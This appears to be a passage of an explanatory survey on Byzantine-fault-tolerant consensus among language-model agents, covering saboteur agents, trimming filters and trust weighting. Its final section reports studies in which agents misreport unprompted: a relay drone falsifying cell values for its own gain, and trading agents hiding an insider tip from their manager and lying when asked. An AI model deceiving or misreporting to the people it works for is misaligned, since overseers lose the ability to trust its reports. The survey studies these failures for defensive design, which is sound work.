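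The paper describes the second prompt as omitting any mention of Byzantine agents, but the printed version states that there are none and tells the agents to trust one another. It also lists missing the deadline as the only way to lose, whereas a warned agent also loses if the game stops while honest agents hold different numbers. The gap of 16 percentage points is therefore between a warning and a reassurance, under rules that make warned agents more cautious about stopping. Comparing a bare warning with a prompt that doesn't mention Byzantine agents might produce a smaller gap.

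Still, a warning could plausibly slow a group down, because the warned agents must decide whether to wait for an agent that proposes a different number from the rest. That agent may be slow to converge, or it may be a saboteur that never will. The instructions do not settle this, since one line requires all agents to propose the same value and another requires only the honest ones to.

A stag hunt game produced a similar effect. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four agents play it, each announcing one word before choosing whether to cooperate. Each agent earned 10 points if all four cooperated, but an agent earned nothing if it cooperated and another did not. The safe choice, not cooperating, always earned 3. Some groups could see only part of the announcements, and the researchers either told the agents about this limit or did not.

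| What agents could see | All four cooperated, limit disclosed | All four cooperated, limit not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Every announcement | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' announcements | 5% | 100% |
| Only a central agent's (the central agent saw all) | 0% | 80% |

The percentages refer to rounds, with 20 games of five rounds in each condition. Missing information cannot explain the collapse, because agents that lacked the same information without knowing it cooperated almost every time. There is a gap even in the first row, where nothing was hidden in either version. The less informative prompt also left out the number of players, so the two versions differed in more than one way. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that an agent that knows about unseen messages starts to worry about what the unseen players intend. The main results held when they replaced some of the models with GPT-4o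 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In a stag hunt, that worry is reasonable, since the safe choice guarantees 3 points. In the number game, caution brings no comparable reward, yet warned agents still did worse. Reassuring agents doesn't solve the problem if some of them really are Byzantine. A quorum rule works better because it protects the group without requiring each agent to judge whom to suspect.

### Eight honest agents and up to four Byzantine ones

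Berdoz and colleagues next took eight honest agents running Qwen3-14B and added between one and four Byzantine agents. They ran each combination 25 times.

| Byzantine agents (f) | All agents (n) | 3f + 1 | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents that can hold out without blocking the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

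The last column assumes that the Byzantine agents never vote to stop. Only the group with four Byzantine agents violates n ≥ 3f + 1. But Berdoz and colleagues report that a single Byzantine agent already makes the success rate collapse, so violating the bound cannot explain the failures.

The bound is in any case too strict for agreement in this game and too weak for validity. Byzantine agents cannot equivocate, so everyone sees the same list of numbers, and any fixed rule applied to that list produces agreement, even with four Byzantine agents out of twelve. For validity, as the previous section showed, the agents can be certain that a number came from an honest agent only if at least f + 1 agents report it. Even with one Byzantine agent, that means two reports of the same number, and because there are 51 possible numbers, it would take 52 reports to guarantee a repeat.

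A simple rule would do well even without guaranteeing a valid result. Suppose nine agents, one of them Byzantine, propose their starting numbers and then all adopt the median. If the Byzantine agent proposes 25, the middle of the scale, its number becomes the median in roughly a quarter of runs. The group would agree every time, and about three quarters of the results would be valid.

Prompted agents do not seem to find such a rule when given more time. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, fifteen honest agents running a 3-billion-parameter Llama model faced six Byzantine ones, which satisfies the bound. The honest agents did not agree in any of the ten runs, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. They did not have to vote on when to stop, so voting cannot be the only obstacle. Agreement improved sharply once a filter discarded extreme proposals before the agents saw them.

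### Why the groups stall

In Berdoz and colleagues' game, Byzantine agents rarely led a group to an invalid result. Most failed runs reached the deadline without agreement. Schedulers would be better off failing this way, because a group without a planning figure can use yesterday's, while a group that has committed to conflicting figures may not notice the conflict.

The rules of the game favour this outcome. Stopping the game requires two thirds of the votes, so Byzantine agents cannot end it alone. With one Byzantine agent among nine, at least five honest agents would have to vote to stop too early or on an invalid number. Byzantine agents can delay a decision much more easily. If three or four of them keep voting to continue, all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round, so one hesitant honest agent is enough to keep the game going.

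The honest agents also have to recognise that they have agreed. They are told to vote to stop when the honest agents appear to share a number, but they do not know which agents are honest. If eight agents propose 22 and one proposes 40, an observer who knows that the ninth is Byzantine can see that the honest agents have agreed. An honest agent that has only been warned that some agents may be Byzantine may keep trying to persuade the ninth.

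The Byzantine agents had little reason to aim for a wrong value, because their prompt instructed them to prevent agreement, counted a timeout as a win, and described voting to continue as usually the best choice. The experiment therefore shows that a few obstructive agents can stall a group, but it provides little evidence about whether the same honest agents would resist an agent pushing them toward a particular false number. A scheduler trying to keep its machine free would have reason to do that, and would gain nothing from a timeout if the others then fell back on its true figure from yesterday.

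### A single insider among GPT-4o agents

One hostile agent did far less damage in another experiment. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, asked GPT-4o agents to gather at one position on a line from 0 to 20 within ten rounds. Each group had three honest agents. The fourth member was either another honest agent, a model prompted to sabotage the group, or an attacker the researchers had trained to do so.

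The honest agents reached agreement in 95% of runs without an insider, 86% with the prompted insider and 83% with the trained one. Each figure is an average over ten kinds of group, with 50 runs of each. The drop from 95% is too large to be due to chance, but the three-point difference between the two insiders could be. Results also varied with the personalities assigned to the honest agents. Groups of two stubborn agents and one neutral agent agreed more often with an insider than without one, and in groups of three easily swayed agents, the prompted insider reduced agreement more than the trained one did.

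These groups only just satisfied the classical bound, with n = 4 and f = 1, yet they did much better than the groups of nine in the game of Berdoz and colleagues. Part of the difference is probably due to their easier task, in which any common position counted and the agents did not have to vote on whether they had reached it. The groups also ran a different model, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the rules.

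### From small models to frontier models

The two Qwen models are small by current standards, so the rates that Berdoz and colleagues measured are not a reliable guide to the best systems of late 2026. Increasing model size from 8 to 14 billion parameters raised the success rate by more than 50 percentage points, which suggests that the rates depend heavily on the model.

The study closest to a replication with a frontier model had no Byzantine agents. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) placed 36 agents in a network and gave them 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. Half of the agents would earn slightly more from red and half from blue, but none would earn anything unless they all agreed. Agents could see only their neighbours' choices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached consensus in 129 of 180 games, while six older open models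 did so in 165 of 2,160.

Those totals understate the difference, because most of the open models' successes came in games where agents could message the whole network. Jones and colleagues did not run that condition with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the six conditions that all seven models played, the open models succeeded in 2 of 1,080 games. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up its preferred colour more readily to follow the majority around it, and its messages included information about what other parts of the network were doing.

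Model size alone did not determine whether agents reached consensus. When agents could message everyone and their prompts described the other players as language models, the smallest open model, with 3 billion parameters, reached consensus in all 30 games, while two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters reached it in none.

The shape of the network still mattered for the frontier model. When Jones and colleagues arranged the 36 agents in nine tight groups of four with few links between them, GPT-5.6 Sol reached consensus in 18 of 30 games with messages and never without them. An agent that follows the majority of its neighbours has no reason to change colour once its own group agrees, even if the next group has settled on the other colour.

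Recent models also differ in ways that their general strength does not predict. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), GPT-6 Astra agents coordinated without being asked in 50 of 50 runs, Claude Sonnet 5 agents in 2 of 50, and agents using a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro in none of 50. These differences are a reason for developers to test the model they intend to use, although the task did not involve consensus.

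None of this shows how frontier agents would cope with Byzantine ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's readiness to follow a majority helped it when everyone was sincere, but might make it easier to mislead when several agents coordinate a lie. Experiments with agents prompted to sabotage a group give only partial evidence about that risk. If a weak saboteur with a single strategy can stall a group, a more capable one presumably could too by copying the strategy, but a group's success against the weak one is little evidence that it would withstand the capable one. These experiments also can't show how often agents would lie without instructions to sabotage.

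Changing the protocol may reduce deadlock, in which agents block one another completely, more than changing the model. *DPBench* (2026) measured how often agents competing for shared resources deadlocked. When all agents acted at once, deadlock occurred in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2, 55% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for agents that chose at random. Under a different protocol, Gemini 2.5 Flash did not deadlock in any run.

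## Limiting how far a false value can move the result

Agents cannot tell from messages alone that a scheduler has read 28 idle cores and reported 12, but they can limit how far the false figure moves the result. If they need a single planning figure rather than every reading, they can combine the reports so that up to f liars cannot push the result outside the range of honest values.

*Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986) described the standard method. It relaxes consensus to approximate agreement, in which the non-faulty participants may decide on different values within a chosen distance ε of one another. Each decision must also lie within the range of those participants' starting values, a condition called validity. The schedulers could set ε to one core, since a plan that assumes 24 idle cores hardly conflicts with one that assumes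 25.

### Dropping f values from each end

In each round, every agent takes four steps:

1. It sends its current value to all the agents, including itself.
2. It collects n values, filling in an arbitrary one for any agent that sent nothing.
3. It sorts the values and discards the f smallest and the f largest.
4. It averages the rest, or a fixed selection of them, and adopts the result as its new value.

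The third step is the trimming filter. Papers call the whole family of methods MSR, for "mean-subsequence-reduced".

Suppose f = 2 and the five honest schedulers hold 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28, which have a mean of 24. The table shows one round for each of three pairs of false reports.

| The liars report | All seven reports, sorted | Left after trimming | Trimmed mean | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
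| 0 and 50 | 0, 20, 22, 24, 26, 28, 50 | 22, 24, 26 | 24 | 24.3 |
| 100 and 100 | 20, 22, 24, 26, 28, 100, 100 | 24, 26, 28 | 26 | 45.7 |
| 28 and 28 | 20, 22, 24, 26, 28, 28, 28 | 24, 26, 28 | 26 | 25.1 |

The filter removes every value outside the honest range. If it kept a report below 20, the two reports it dropped from the bottom would also be below 20. All three would have to come from liars, because every honest report is at least 20, but there are only two liars. The same argument applies at the top. The filter does this without identifying the liars, and in the first row it discards the honest 20 and 28 along with the false values.

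With these honest values, the liars can move the trimmed mean no higher than 26 and no lower than 22. A report of one million has the same effect as a report of 28.

### Closing the gap round by round

If all the agents receive the same seven reports, they compute the same figure and need only one round. The later rounds deal with equivocation, in which a liar sends different values to different agents. Suppose the liars send 0 to the agents holding 20, 22 and 24, and 100 to the agents holding 26 and 28. After trimming, the first three agents are left with 20, 22 and 24 and move to 22. The other two are left with 24, 26 and 28 and move to 26. The honest values now span 4 cores instead of 8.

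In the second round, the liars do the same. The three agents at 22 stay there, and the two at 26 are left with 22, 26 and 26. The rule chosen by Dolev and colleagues averages the smallest surviving value and every f-th one after it. For seven agents and f = 2, those are the lowest and highest of the three survivors, so the two agents move to 24. After a third round, the agents hold 22 and 23, within one core of each other.

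Dolev and colleagues prove that if n ≥ 3f + 1, the spread of the honest values at least halves every round, whatever the liars do. Averaging all the survivors would be slower in the worst case. If three honest agents hold 20 and two hold 28, equivocating liars can leave them at 20 and 25.3, two thirds of the original gap, while the rule above leaves them at 20 and 24. The spread shrinks faster when there are fewer liars. With seven agents and f = 1, each round cuts it to at most a fifth of its previous size.

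The agents also have to know when to stop. Each one calculates how many halvings would reduce the range of the values it received in the first round, which must include all the honest ones, to ε. Liars can inflate this estimate, but it grows slowly with the size of the false value, and a report of one million leads to 20 rounds. An agent that finishes marks its last value as final, and the others reuse that value in their remaining rounds.

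The method works even when message delays have no limit, a setting in which Fischer and colleagues showed that no algorithm can guarantee an exact decision. Each agent then waits for only n − f values, so two agents may work from lists that differ in up to 2f entries. Dolev and colleagues' asynchronous algorithm needs n ≥ 5f + 1 to make up for this, so seven schedulers could tolerate one liar, but tolerating two would take eleven.

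In both versions, f limits how many agents are faulty at once. Different agents may be faulty in different rounds, and an agent that recovers can rejoin by sending any value. This suits language models, which may give a wild answer in one round and a sensible one in the next.

### Plausible lies and honest outliers

In the last row of the table, both liars report 28 and the trimmed mean is 26, which is further from the honest mean than the plain average of 25.1. The filter removes two true low values and leaves 28s at the top of the list. It guarantees that the result stays within the range of honest values, but it does not detect a plausible lie and can increase the lie's effect on the result.

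The guarantee also doesn't account for the liars' true capacity. If their two machines have 5 idle cores each, the average across all seven machines is about 18.6 idle cores, yet the group plans for 26. Every honest agent has a value consistent with the rules, but jobs sent to the two busy machines will still have to wait.

The filter can also distort the result when every agent is truthful. If two of the seven machines are nearly full and report 2 and 3 idle cores, the filter discards both reports and returns 22, while the true average is 17.9. When seven sensors measure the same temperature, an outlier is probably an error, so dropping it loses little. But the schedulers' readings differ because the machines differ, and the outliers may be what a planner most needs to know.

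Choosing f too small is worse than choosing it too large. If the agents drop only one value from each end while two liars report 100, one false 100 remains and the trimmed mean is 40. Choosing f larger than necessary discards information. With seven agents, f = 3 leaves only the median, though using the median also makes lying useless under some conditions.

### Agents that hear only some of the others

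In a large group, each agent may hear only from some of the others, its neighbours. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (Vaidya, Tseng and Liang, 2012) studies a local version of the filter. Each agent trims the values it receives from its neighbours, then averages the rest with its own value, which it never discards. Each agent needs at least 2f + 1 neighbours, but even that may not be enough.

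Suppose eight agents sit at the corners of a cube, with f = 1, and each hears the three agents it shares an edge with. The four on the top face hold 20 and the four on the bottom face hold 28. A top agent hears 20, 20 and 28, drops the lowest and highest, and keeps 20. A bottom agent hears 20, 28 and 28 and keeps 28. No agent has lied, but their values never change, because each agent has only one neighbour on the opposite face and the filter always removes a single dissenting value.

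To rule out such deadlocks, the network needs enough links between groups of honest agents. For any set of f or fewer faulty agents and any two non-overlapping groups of the remaining agents, at least one group must contain an agent that hears from at least f + 1 honest agents outside that group. If those outside values are all higher than the group's, trimming the top f cannot remove all of them, so the agent's value moves. Vaidya and colleagues prove that approximate agreement is possible with the local filter exactly when the network meets this condition.

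A network can fail the test even if each agent hears all but one of the others. In one example, the seven schedulers are numbered 1 to 7, and each hears everyone except the next in line, so agent 1 does not hear agent 2, and agent 7 does not hear agent 1. Agents 6 and 7 lie, sending 0 to the agents holding 20 and 100 to the agents holding 28.

| Agent | Own value | Values it hears, sorted | Left after trimming |
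|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0, 0, 20, 28, 28 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 0, 0, 20, 28, 28 | 20 |
| 2 | 28 | 20, 28, 28, 100, 100 | 28 |
| 4 | 28 | 20, 20, 28, 100, 100 | 28 |
| 5 | 28 | 20, 20, 28, 28, 100 | 28 |

No agent changes its value, and the liars can keep this up forever. A more sophisticated average would not help, because Agent 1 receives two zeros and two 28s and cannot tell which pair is false. Moving below 20 could take it outside the honest range if the zeros are false, and moving above 20 could do so if the 28s are false. Its only safe choice is to stay at 20.

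This proof covers only agents that base each new value on their current value and the latest messages. If agents also relay what they hear, as Lamport's generals do, fewer links can be enough. In the cube, for instance, three separate routes connect any two agents, which is enough for relaying protocols to tolerate one liar. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) describes the stronger requirement as the tradeoff for a computationally tractable algorithm.

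The filter can still work with far fewer links than it would take to connect every pair of agents. Vaidya and colleagues show that it works if 2f + 1 core agents all hear one another and every other agent exchanges values with the whole core. For twenty agents and f = 2, this takes 85 two-way links instead of 190.

Researchers often use a simpler measure called r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its group. According to *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012), the local filter works on any (2f + 1)-robust network in which no honest agent has more than f faulty neighbours, however many faulty agents there are in total.

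This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For f = 2, it requires the network to be 5-robust. If all seven schedulers hear one another and split into groups of three and four, no agent has more than four neighbours outside its group, so the network is not 5-robust, but trimming still works.

Checking a large network is hard because the number of possible groupings grows exponentially with the number of agents. Each agent can be in the faulty set, one of the two groups or the remainder, so n agents can be grouped in up to 4ⁿ ways, which is about 16,000 for seven agents and a trillion for twenty.

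### Fifteen Llama agents behind a filter

Anand and Pappas tested trimming on language-model agents in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, the study in which fifteen honest agents never agreed when they faced six Byzantine ones. To succeed, the honest agents must all hold the same whole number between 0 and 50 after a fixed number of rounds. Any common number counts, unlike in the game of Berdoz and colleagues. Each honest agent sees its own number, the previous round's proposals and the deadline, but has no memory of earlier rounds. The honest agents are prompted to move towards the bulk of the other proposals.

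The filter runs outside the model and removes the f lowest and f highest proposals. The agent then reads the rest and chooses its next number freely, so it could read 22, 24 and 26 and still answer 40. The convergence proofs do not apply because they require every honest agent to average the remaining proposals by a fixed rule.

In the main experiment, which used 30 runs for each number of Byzantine agents, agreement without the filter became steadily less common as that number rose. With the filter, the honest agents agreed in nearly all runs. Anand and Pappas also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, with ten runs for each combination:

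| Temperature | Filter | No Byzantine agents | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Off | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.3 | On | not tested | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | Off | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.5 | On | not tested | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | Off | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | On | not tested | 100% | 90% |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. By the usual 95% interval, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, and three out of ten with anything from 11% to 60%. The unfiltered results fluctuate accordingly. Against two Byzantine agents, honest agents succeeded in 40% of runs with 10 rounds, 70% with 20 and 20% with 30. The percentages are therefore imprecise, but the filter's advantage is too large and consistent to be noise, except perhaps at temperature 0.3 with two Byzantine agents.

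The filter also worked when it discarded more than necessary. With f fixed at 6, the honest agents agreed in all ten runs whether there were zero, two or four Byzantine agents. Without the filter, they agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of runs. Anand and Pappas conclude that an upper limit on the number of Byzantine agents is enough. They did not test an f that was too small.

The improvement from 60% to 100% without any Byzantine agents suggests that the filter does more than block false values. With fifteen proposals and f = 6, it keeps only about three from the middle of the list, so an agent told to move towards the bulk of the proposals no longer has to find it. A fixed rule such as taking the median would be enough for agreement, as in the game of Berdoz and colleagues, so the filter may mainly compensate for a small model's trouble with long lists of numbers.

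The adversaries' strategy also made their values easier to filter out. Their prompts told some of them to propose numbers near 50 and others to propose low ones, to pull the honest agents apart. Trimming removes those values, and nobody had told the adversaries that a filter was in use. The filter kept working even when there were too many adversaries to satisfy n ≥ 3f + 1, which Anand and Pappas attribute to this strategy. Failing to meet this condition means only that some adversary could defeat the group, and these adversaries did not try the methods that would. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary could evade the filter by staying inside the honest range, as the liars reporting 28 do.

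Anand and Pappas also ran the local filter on a network with some links missing. They checked every possible grouping and found that the network meets the condition of Vaidya and colleagues for up to four Byzantine agents but not for five. With up to four, unfiltered agents already agreed in most runs, and the filter did at least as well but added little. They suggest that the network's many links already made it robust, but unfiltered agents did badly in a network where everyone hears everyone, which has even more links. Perhaps shorter lists of proposals helped here as well, though the experiment cannot show this.

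### Trimming answers that have no order

Answers to a question cannot be sorted by size, so *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) has each agent sort them by apparent quality. In every round, an agent scores its own answer and each neighbour's answer between 0 and 1 for correctness. It discards up to f of the neighbours' answers that score below its own, starting with the worst, then reads the rest and revises its answer. Because agents discard answers only from the bottom of the list, the method requires a network that is (f + 1)-robust instead of (2f + 1)-robust.

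They tested this on groups of seven, made up of four agents with a stronger model, two with a weaker one and an adversary that always answered wrongly. They compared it with an earlier method that relies on the confidence agents report about themselves, and had the adversary always claim full confidence. When all the agents could hear one another, the results were as follows:

| Questions | Method | Average accuracy before discussion | After |
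|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | Self-reported confidence | 52.7% | 42.3% |
| 100 mathematics problems | Scoring by the receiver | 53.7% | 54.1% |
| 30 common-sense questions | Self-reported confidence | 69.0% | 14.3% |
| 30 common-sense questions | Scoring by the receiver | 69.5% | 69.5% |

These averages include the adversary's wrong answers. The filter prevented the damage, but the discussion achieved little. On the mathematics problems, the weaker agents improved from 26% to 34%, while the stronger ones fell from 81% to 78%.

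The guarantee is also weaker than the one for numbers. It ensures only that the receiver scores a surviving answer at least as high as the worst answer from a reliable agent. If the receiver cannot tell that a convincing answer is wrong, that answer may score highly and survive.

### Weighting neighbours by separate evidence

Trimming uses only the reported values, so it cannot distinguish a liar from an honest outlier. In other work, robots that communicate by radio can also analyse the signal itself for signs that an attacker has faked or altered a transmission, whatever value the message contains.

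Ballotta and Yemini (2024), in *The Role of Confidence for Trust-based Resilient Consensus (Extended Version)*, assume that each message from agent j to agent i comes with a trust reading α between 0 and 1. Readings above ½ suggest a legitimate transmission and readings below ½ a malicious one, but any single reading may be wrong. Agent i therefore adds up α − ½ over all the messages it has received from agent j, and trusts that agent as long as the total is not negative. In the later version of the rule, it then updates its value x as follows:

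xᵢ(t + 1) = λₜ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − λₜ) · (average of the current values of agent i and the neighbours it trusts).

The weight λₜ represents an agent's doubt about which other agents to trust. It starts high, which keeps the agent close to its own initial value, and shrinks as the readings accumulate. Ballotta and Yemini use λₜ = c·e^(−γt), where γ sets how fast λₜ decreases.

Suppose the scheduler holding 20 has not yet excluded either liar, and both report 100. The average of all seven reports is 45.7. With λ₀ = 0.9, the scheduler moves only to 0.9 · 20 + 0.1 · 45.7 = 22.6. Later, when λ is close to zero, it relies almost entirely on the agents it trusts, but by then it has probably excluded the liars.

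The number of messages needed to judge an agent depends on how informative the readings are. If an agent's average reading differs from ½ by E, the probability of misjudging that agent after m messages is at most e^(−2E²m). For average readings of 0.7 and 0.3, this bound falls below 1% after 58 messages. For 0.55 and 0.45, it takes more than 900.

In simulations with 50 legitimate agents and 10 malicious ones, Ballotta and Yemini found that slower decay worked better when readings were less certain. With averages of 0.7 and 0.3, the group ended closest to the correct consensus at γ = 0.05, which halves the doubt about every 14 rounds. With averages of 0.55 and 0.45, the best value was 0.01, which halves it about every 69 rounds. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting trade-off. Robots that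 quickly stop relying on their initial values agree sooner, but on a less accurate figure, because early mistakes about whom to trust have already affected it.

Ballotta and colleagues prove that, with this approach, the legitimate robots reach consensus however many malicious ones there are, provided the legitimate ones can still pass information among themselves. They criticise trimming filters because these require every robot to know a shared f in advance and the network to be dense, which is impractical to verify even for medium-sized networks.

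All of this depends on the trust readings being right on average. If an honest agent's readings average 0.45, perhaps because of a poor radio link, the others will eventually exclude it for good. The model also assumes that each agent is either legitimate or malicious throughout. An agent whose first 100 messages average 0.7 builds up a total of 20. If it then turns malicious and its readings average 0.3, the others keep trusting it for about 100 more messages, during which λ no longer protects them.

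For the schedulers, a trust reading would also have to measure whether an agent reports its idle cores truthfully. A check on the transmission can confirm that a message came from the machine it names, but it would not catch the agent that reads 28 and reports 12, because that agent sends its message from its own machine over a genuine connection. Useful evidence would have to bear on the number of idle cores, as a record of finished jobs does. If an agent instead distrusted anyone whose figures differed from its own, its evidence would no longer be separate from the reports, and it would first exclude the truthful agents with 2 and 3 idle cores.

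## When agents misreport without being told to

The saboteurs in the consensus games lied because their prompts told them to. A designer also needs to know whether agents that weren't told to lie give false reports, how often, and why. Four studies from 2026 offer evidence. None uses a consensus protocol, but in all four someone has to rely on an agent's statements without being able to check them at the time.

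Misreporting is instructed if a role or an order calls for deception, incentivised if nobody asks for it but the agent's goal rewards it, and uninstructed if the agent is neither told to lie nor rewarded for it. Instructed lies show what a protocol may have to withstand, while the other two kinds show what a developer's own agents may do unprompted. A false statement isn't always a lie, since the agent may have made a mistake, changed its plans, or bluffed in a game where everyone expects bluffing.

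### Impostors who prefer to be vague

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had agents running Llama 3.2 play 1,100 text-only games of Among Us, with four to eight players in each. Most players are crewmates, who win by finishing their tasks or voting out every impostor. The impostors win by killing crewmates until the two sides are equal in number. When a player finds a body or calls a meeting, the survivors talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject. The researchers gave each agent a secret role, an objective and the rules, and let it decide what to say.

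Impostors rarely told outright falsehoods. They deceived mostly with vague or hedged statements that they could defend later. Milkowski and Weninger call this equivocation, in the everyday sense of the word. In consensus theory, equivocation means telling different agents different things, which doesn't happen here because everyone at the meeting hears the same words. Agents became more deceptive under social pressure, but deception was not reliably linked to winning.

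Milkowski and Weninger describe this deception as arising from the agents' goals rather than from instructions. But an impostor can win only by avoiding detection, so its role amounts to an instruction to mislead, and the other players know that someone among them has that role. Their deception is therefore better evidence about role-play than about spontaneous lying. The impostors lied surprisingly little, which Milkowski and Weninger attribute to a conflict between training for factual accuracy and training to complete the task, though an older model may also have been poor at inventing an alibi.

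An agent could not be vague in a consensus protocol. A scheduler has to send a number, so an agent that would rather hedge must choose between the true 28 and a false 12. The game does not show which number such an agent would send.

### A relay that gains by swapping two values

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, studied agents with an incentive to misreport instead of a deceptive role. Two agents act as drones exploring a grid whose cells are worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. One of them, the relay, sees the whole map. The other, its partner, sees nothing and depends on the relay's messages. Each round has five steps:

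1. A coordinator picks four cells and sends them to the relay with their true values.
2. The relay forwards the cells to its partner, with a value for each.
3. The partner chooses a cell and tells the relay.
4. The relay chooses one of the remaining cells.
5. The relay reports both choices to the coordinator.

Both drones should first maximise the team's total score and then, as long as the total does not suffer, their own. In the first round of one run, the relay sent these values:

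| Cell | True value | Value the relay reported |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0,2) | 1 | 2 |
| (1,2) | 2 | 0 |
| (0,1) | −1 | −1 |

The misreport rate for a round is the fraction of cells whose reported value differs from the true one. Here it is 2/4, or 50%. The partner chose (0,2), expecting 2 points, and got 1. The relay then took (1,2), which was worth 2.

If the relay had told the truth, the partner would presumably have taken (1,2) and left (0,2) for the relay. The team would have scored 3 points either way, so the lie only moved one point from the partner to the relay. Under the stated objectives, that made lying the relay's best move. The same thing happened in the other three rounds of this run. The relay finished with 8 points and its partner with 4, and truthful reports would probably have reversed those scores.

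Huang and colleagues ran the experiment eight times, with four rounds in each run. The relay misreported 72 of 128 values (56.2%). The rate in individual runs ranged from 37.5% (6 of 16 values) to 75.0% (12 of 16).

The misreport rate also counts honest mistakes, but most of the misreports were probably lies. Copying four small numbers is easy, and an agent that merely copied badly would be unlikely to favour itself in every round of a run. Across all eight runs, the most common changes were reporting a 2 as a 1 and a 1 as a 2, which is how the relay would swap the two best cells. Some of the lies were unnecessary. In the first round above, lowering (1,2) to 0 would have been enough, because (0,2) would then have looked best even at its true value. The relay misreported 2.25 values per round on average when one false value would usually do, so the rate is a poor measure of how much the partner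 lost.

The setting encouraged these lies because the relay was the only source of information, chose last, and could gain without hurting the team. All eight runs used the same rewards, so the experiment cannot show how often the relay would misreport if it had no score of its own. The partner also had no way to check a value, whereas a real drone would discover what a cell was worth when it arrived.

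Trimming would not have helped the partner, because there was only one report for each cell, just as the schedulers get only one report for each machine.

### Announced attacks that never come

A false announcement about the future is harder to classify. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), agents play a war game in which they build industry and weapons while drawing on a shared biosphere. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. Agents can declare whom they intend to attack, and in some versions they learn how well their neighbours' past declarations matched their actions.

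The rules reward deception. If an attacker has more weapons than its target, both lose as many weapons as the target had, and the attacker can take one unit of industry for each weapon it has left. An attacker with 5 weapons can take up to 2 units from a neighbour with 3 weapons, but up to 4 from a neighbour with only 1. The attacker therefore gains if it can persuade the neighbour not to arm.

Bhandary and colleagues found that agents made deceptive declarations even without explicit permission to lie. Permission made this more common, mainly through what the paper calls bluffing and diversion rather than direct backstabbing. Those terms presumably mean threatening attacks that never came and drawing attention to the wrong target. Agents lied less when they could see how much of the biosphere was left.

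An agent that hasn't been given permission to lie hasn't necessarily been forbidden to, and in a war game it may assume that bluffing is allowed. A broken declaration is also weaker evidence of a lie than a misreported cell value, because the relay had the true value when it sent the false one. An agent that announces an attack and then holds back may have meant what it said and later changed its mind. Only its reasoning at the time of the announcement could show whether it lied.

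The researchers also told the agents that green industry regenerates the biosphere, when in the game it only slows the damage. An agent that repeats this to a neighbour is truthful but wrong. Counting such statements as lies would confuse epistemic faults with misreports.

### An insider tip and a report to the manager

The largest of the four studies, *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), gave agents instructions that ranged from encouraging lies to requiring honesty. It used a simulated investment firm adapted from earlier work by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues. The agent learns from a colleague that a company is about to announce a merger. The public analysis recommends holding the company's shares, and buying them because of the tip would be insider trading. An agent that buys must send its manager a report stating what information it based the decision on. If the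 report hides the tip, the manager asks directly whether the agent knew about the merger in advance.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one agent gathers information, another recommends a strategy, and the third decides and writes the report. They tested seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using four system prompts and five versions of the scenario. They ran each combination 100 times, for a total of 14,000 single-agent runs and 14,000 team runs.

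| Outcome | Single agents | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Bought the shares | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip in the report, among those that bought | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept hiding it when asked, among those that hid it | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams persisted in deception twice as often as single agents, mainly because they bought the shares more often. After buying, both teams and single agents hid the tip about nine times out of ten. If teams had hidden the tip and kept hiding it only as often as single agents did once they had bought the shares, they would still have persisted in deception about 60% of the time.

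Onyame and colleagues state that no prompt explicitly tells agents to deceive the manager. But the "ruthless" prompt, used in a quarter of the runs, encourages them to "cheat, lie, deceive, break laws", so those runs measure instructed misreporting. Excluding them lowers the overall rate of persistent deception to about 21% for single agents and 55% for teams, so the ruthless prompt does not explain the gap between the two.

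The other prompts make it easier to tell the causes of the lie apart. The table shows persistent deception in the harshest version of the scenario, where missing a profit target could lead to layoffs, the firm's closure and the agent's deletion.

| System prompt | Single agents | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Ruthless: encourages lying for profit | 68% | 87% |
| Profit-maximising: judges agents only by profit | 40% | 92% |
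| Neutral: describes the job and nothing more | 28% | 87% |
| Ethical: requires honesty and bans insider trading | 9% | 80% |

The ethical prompt had a strong effect on single agents but little effect on teams. Its effect was larger in the milder versions of the scenario. Across all five versions, 37% of teams given this prompt persisted in deception, compared with 7% of single agents.

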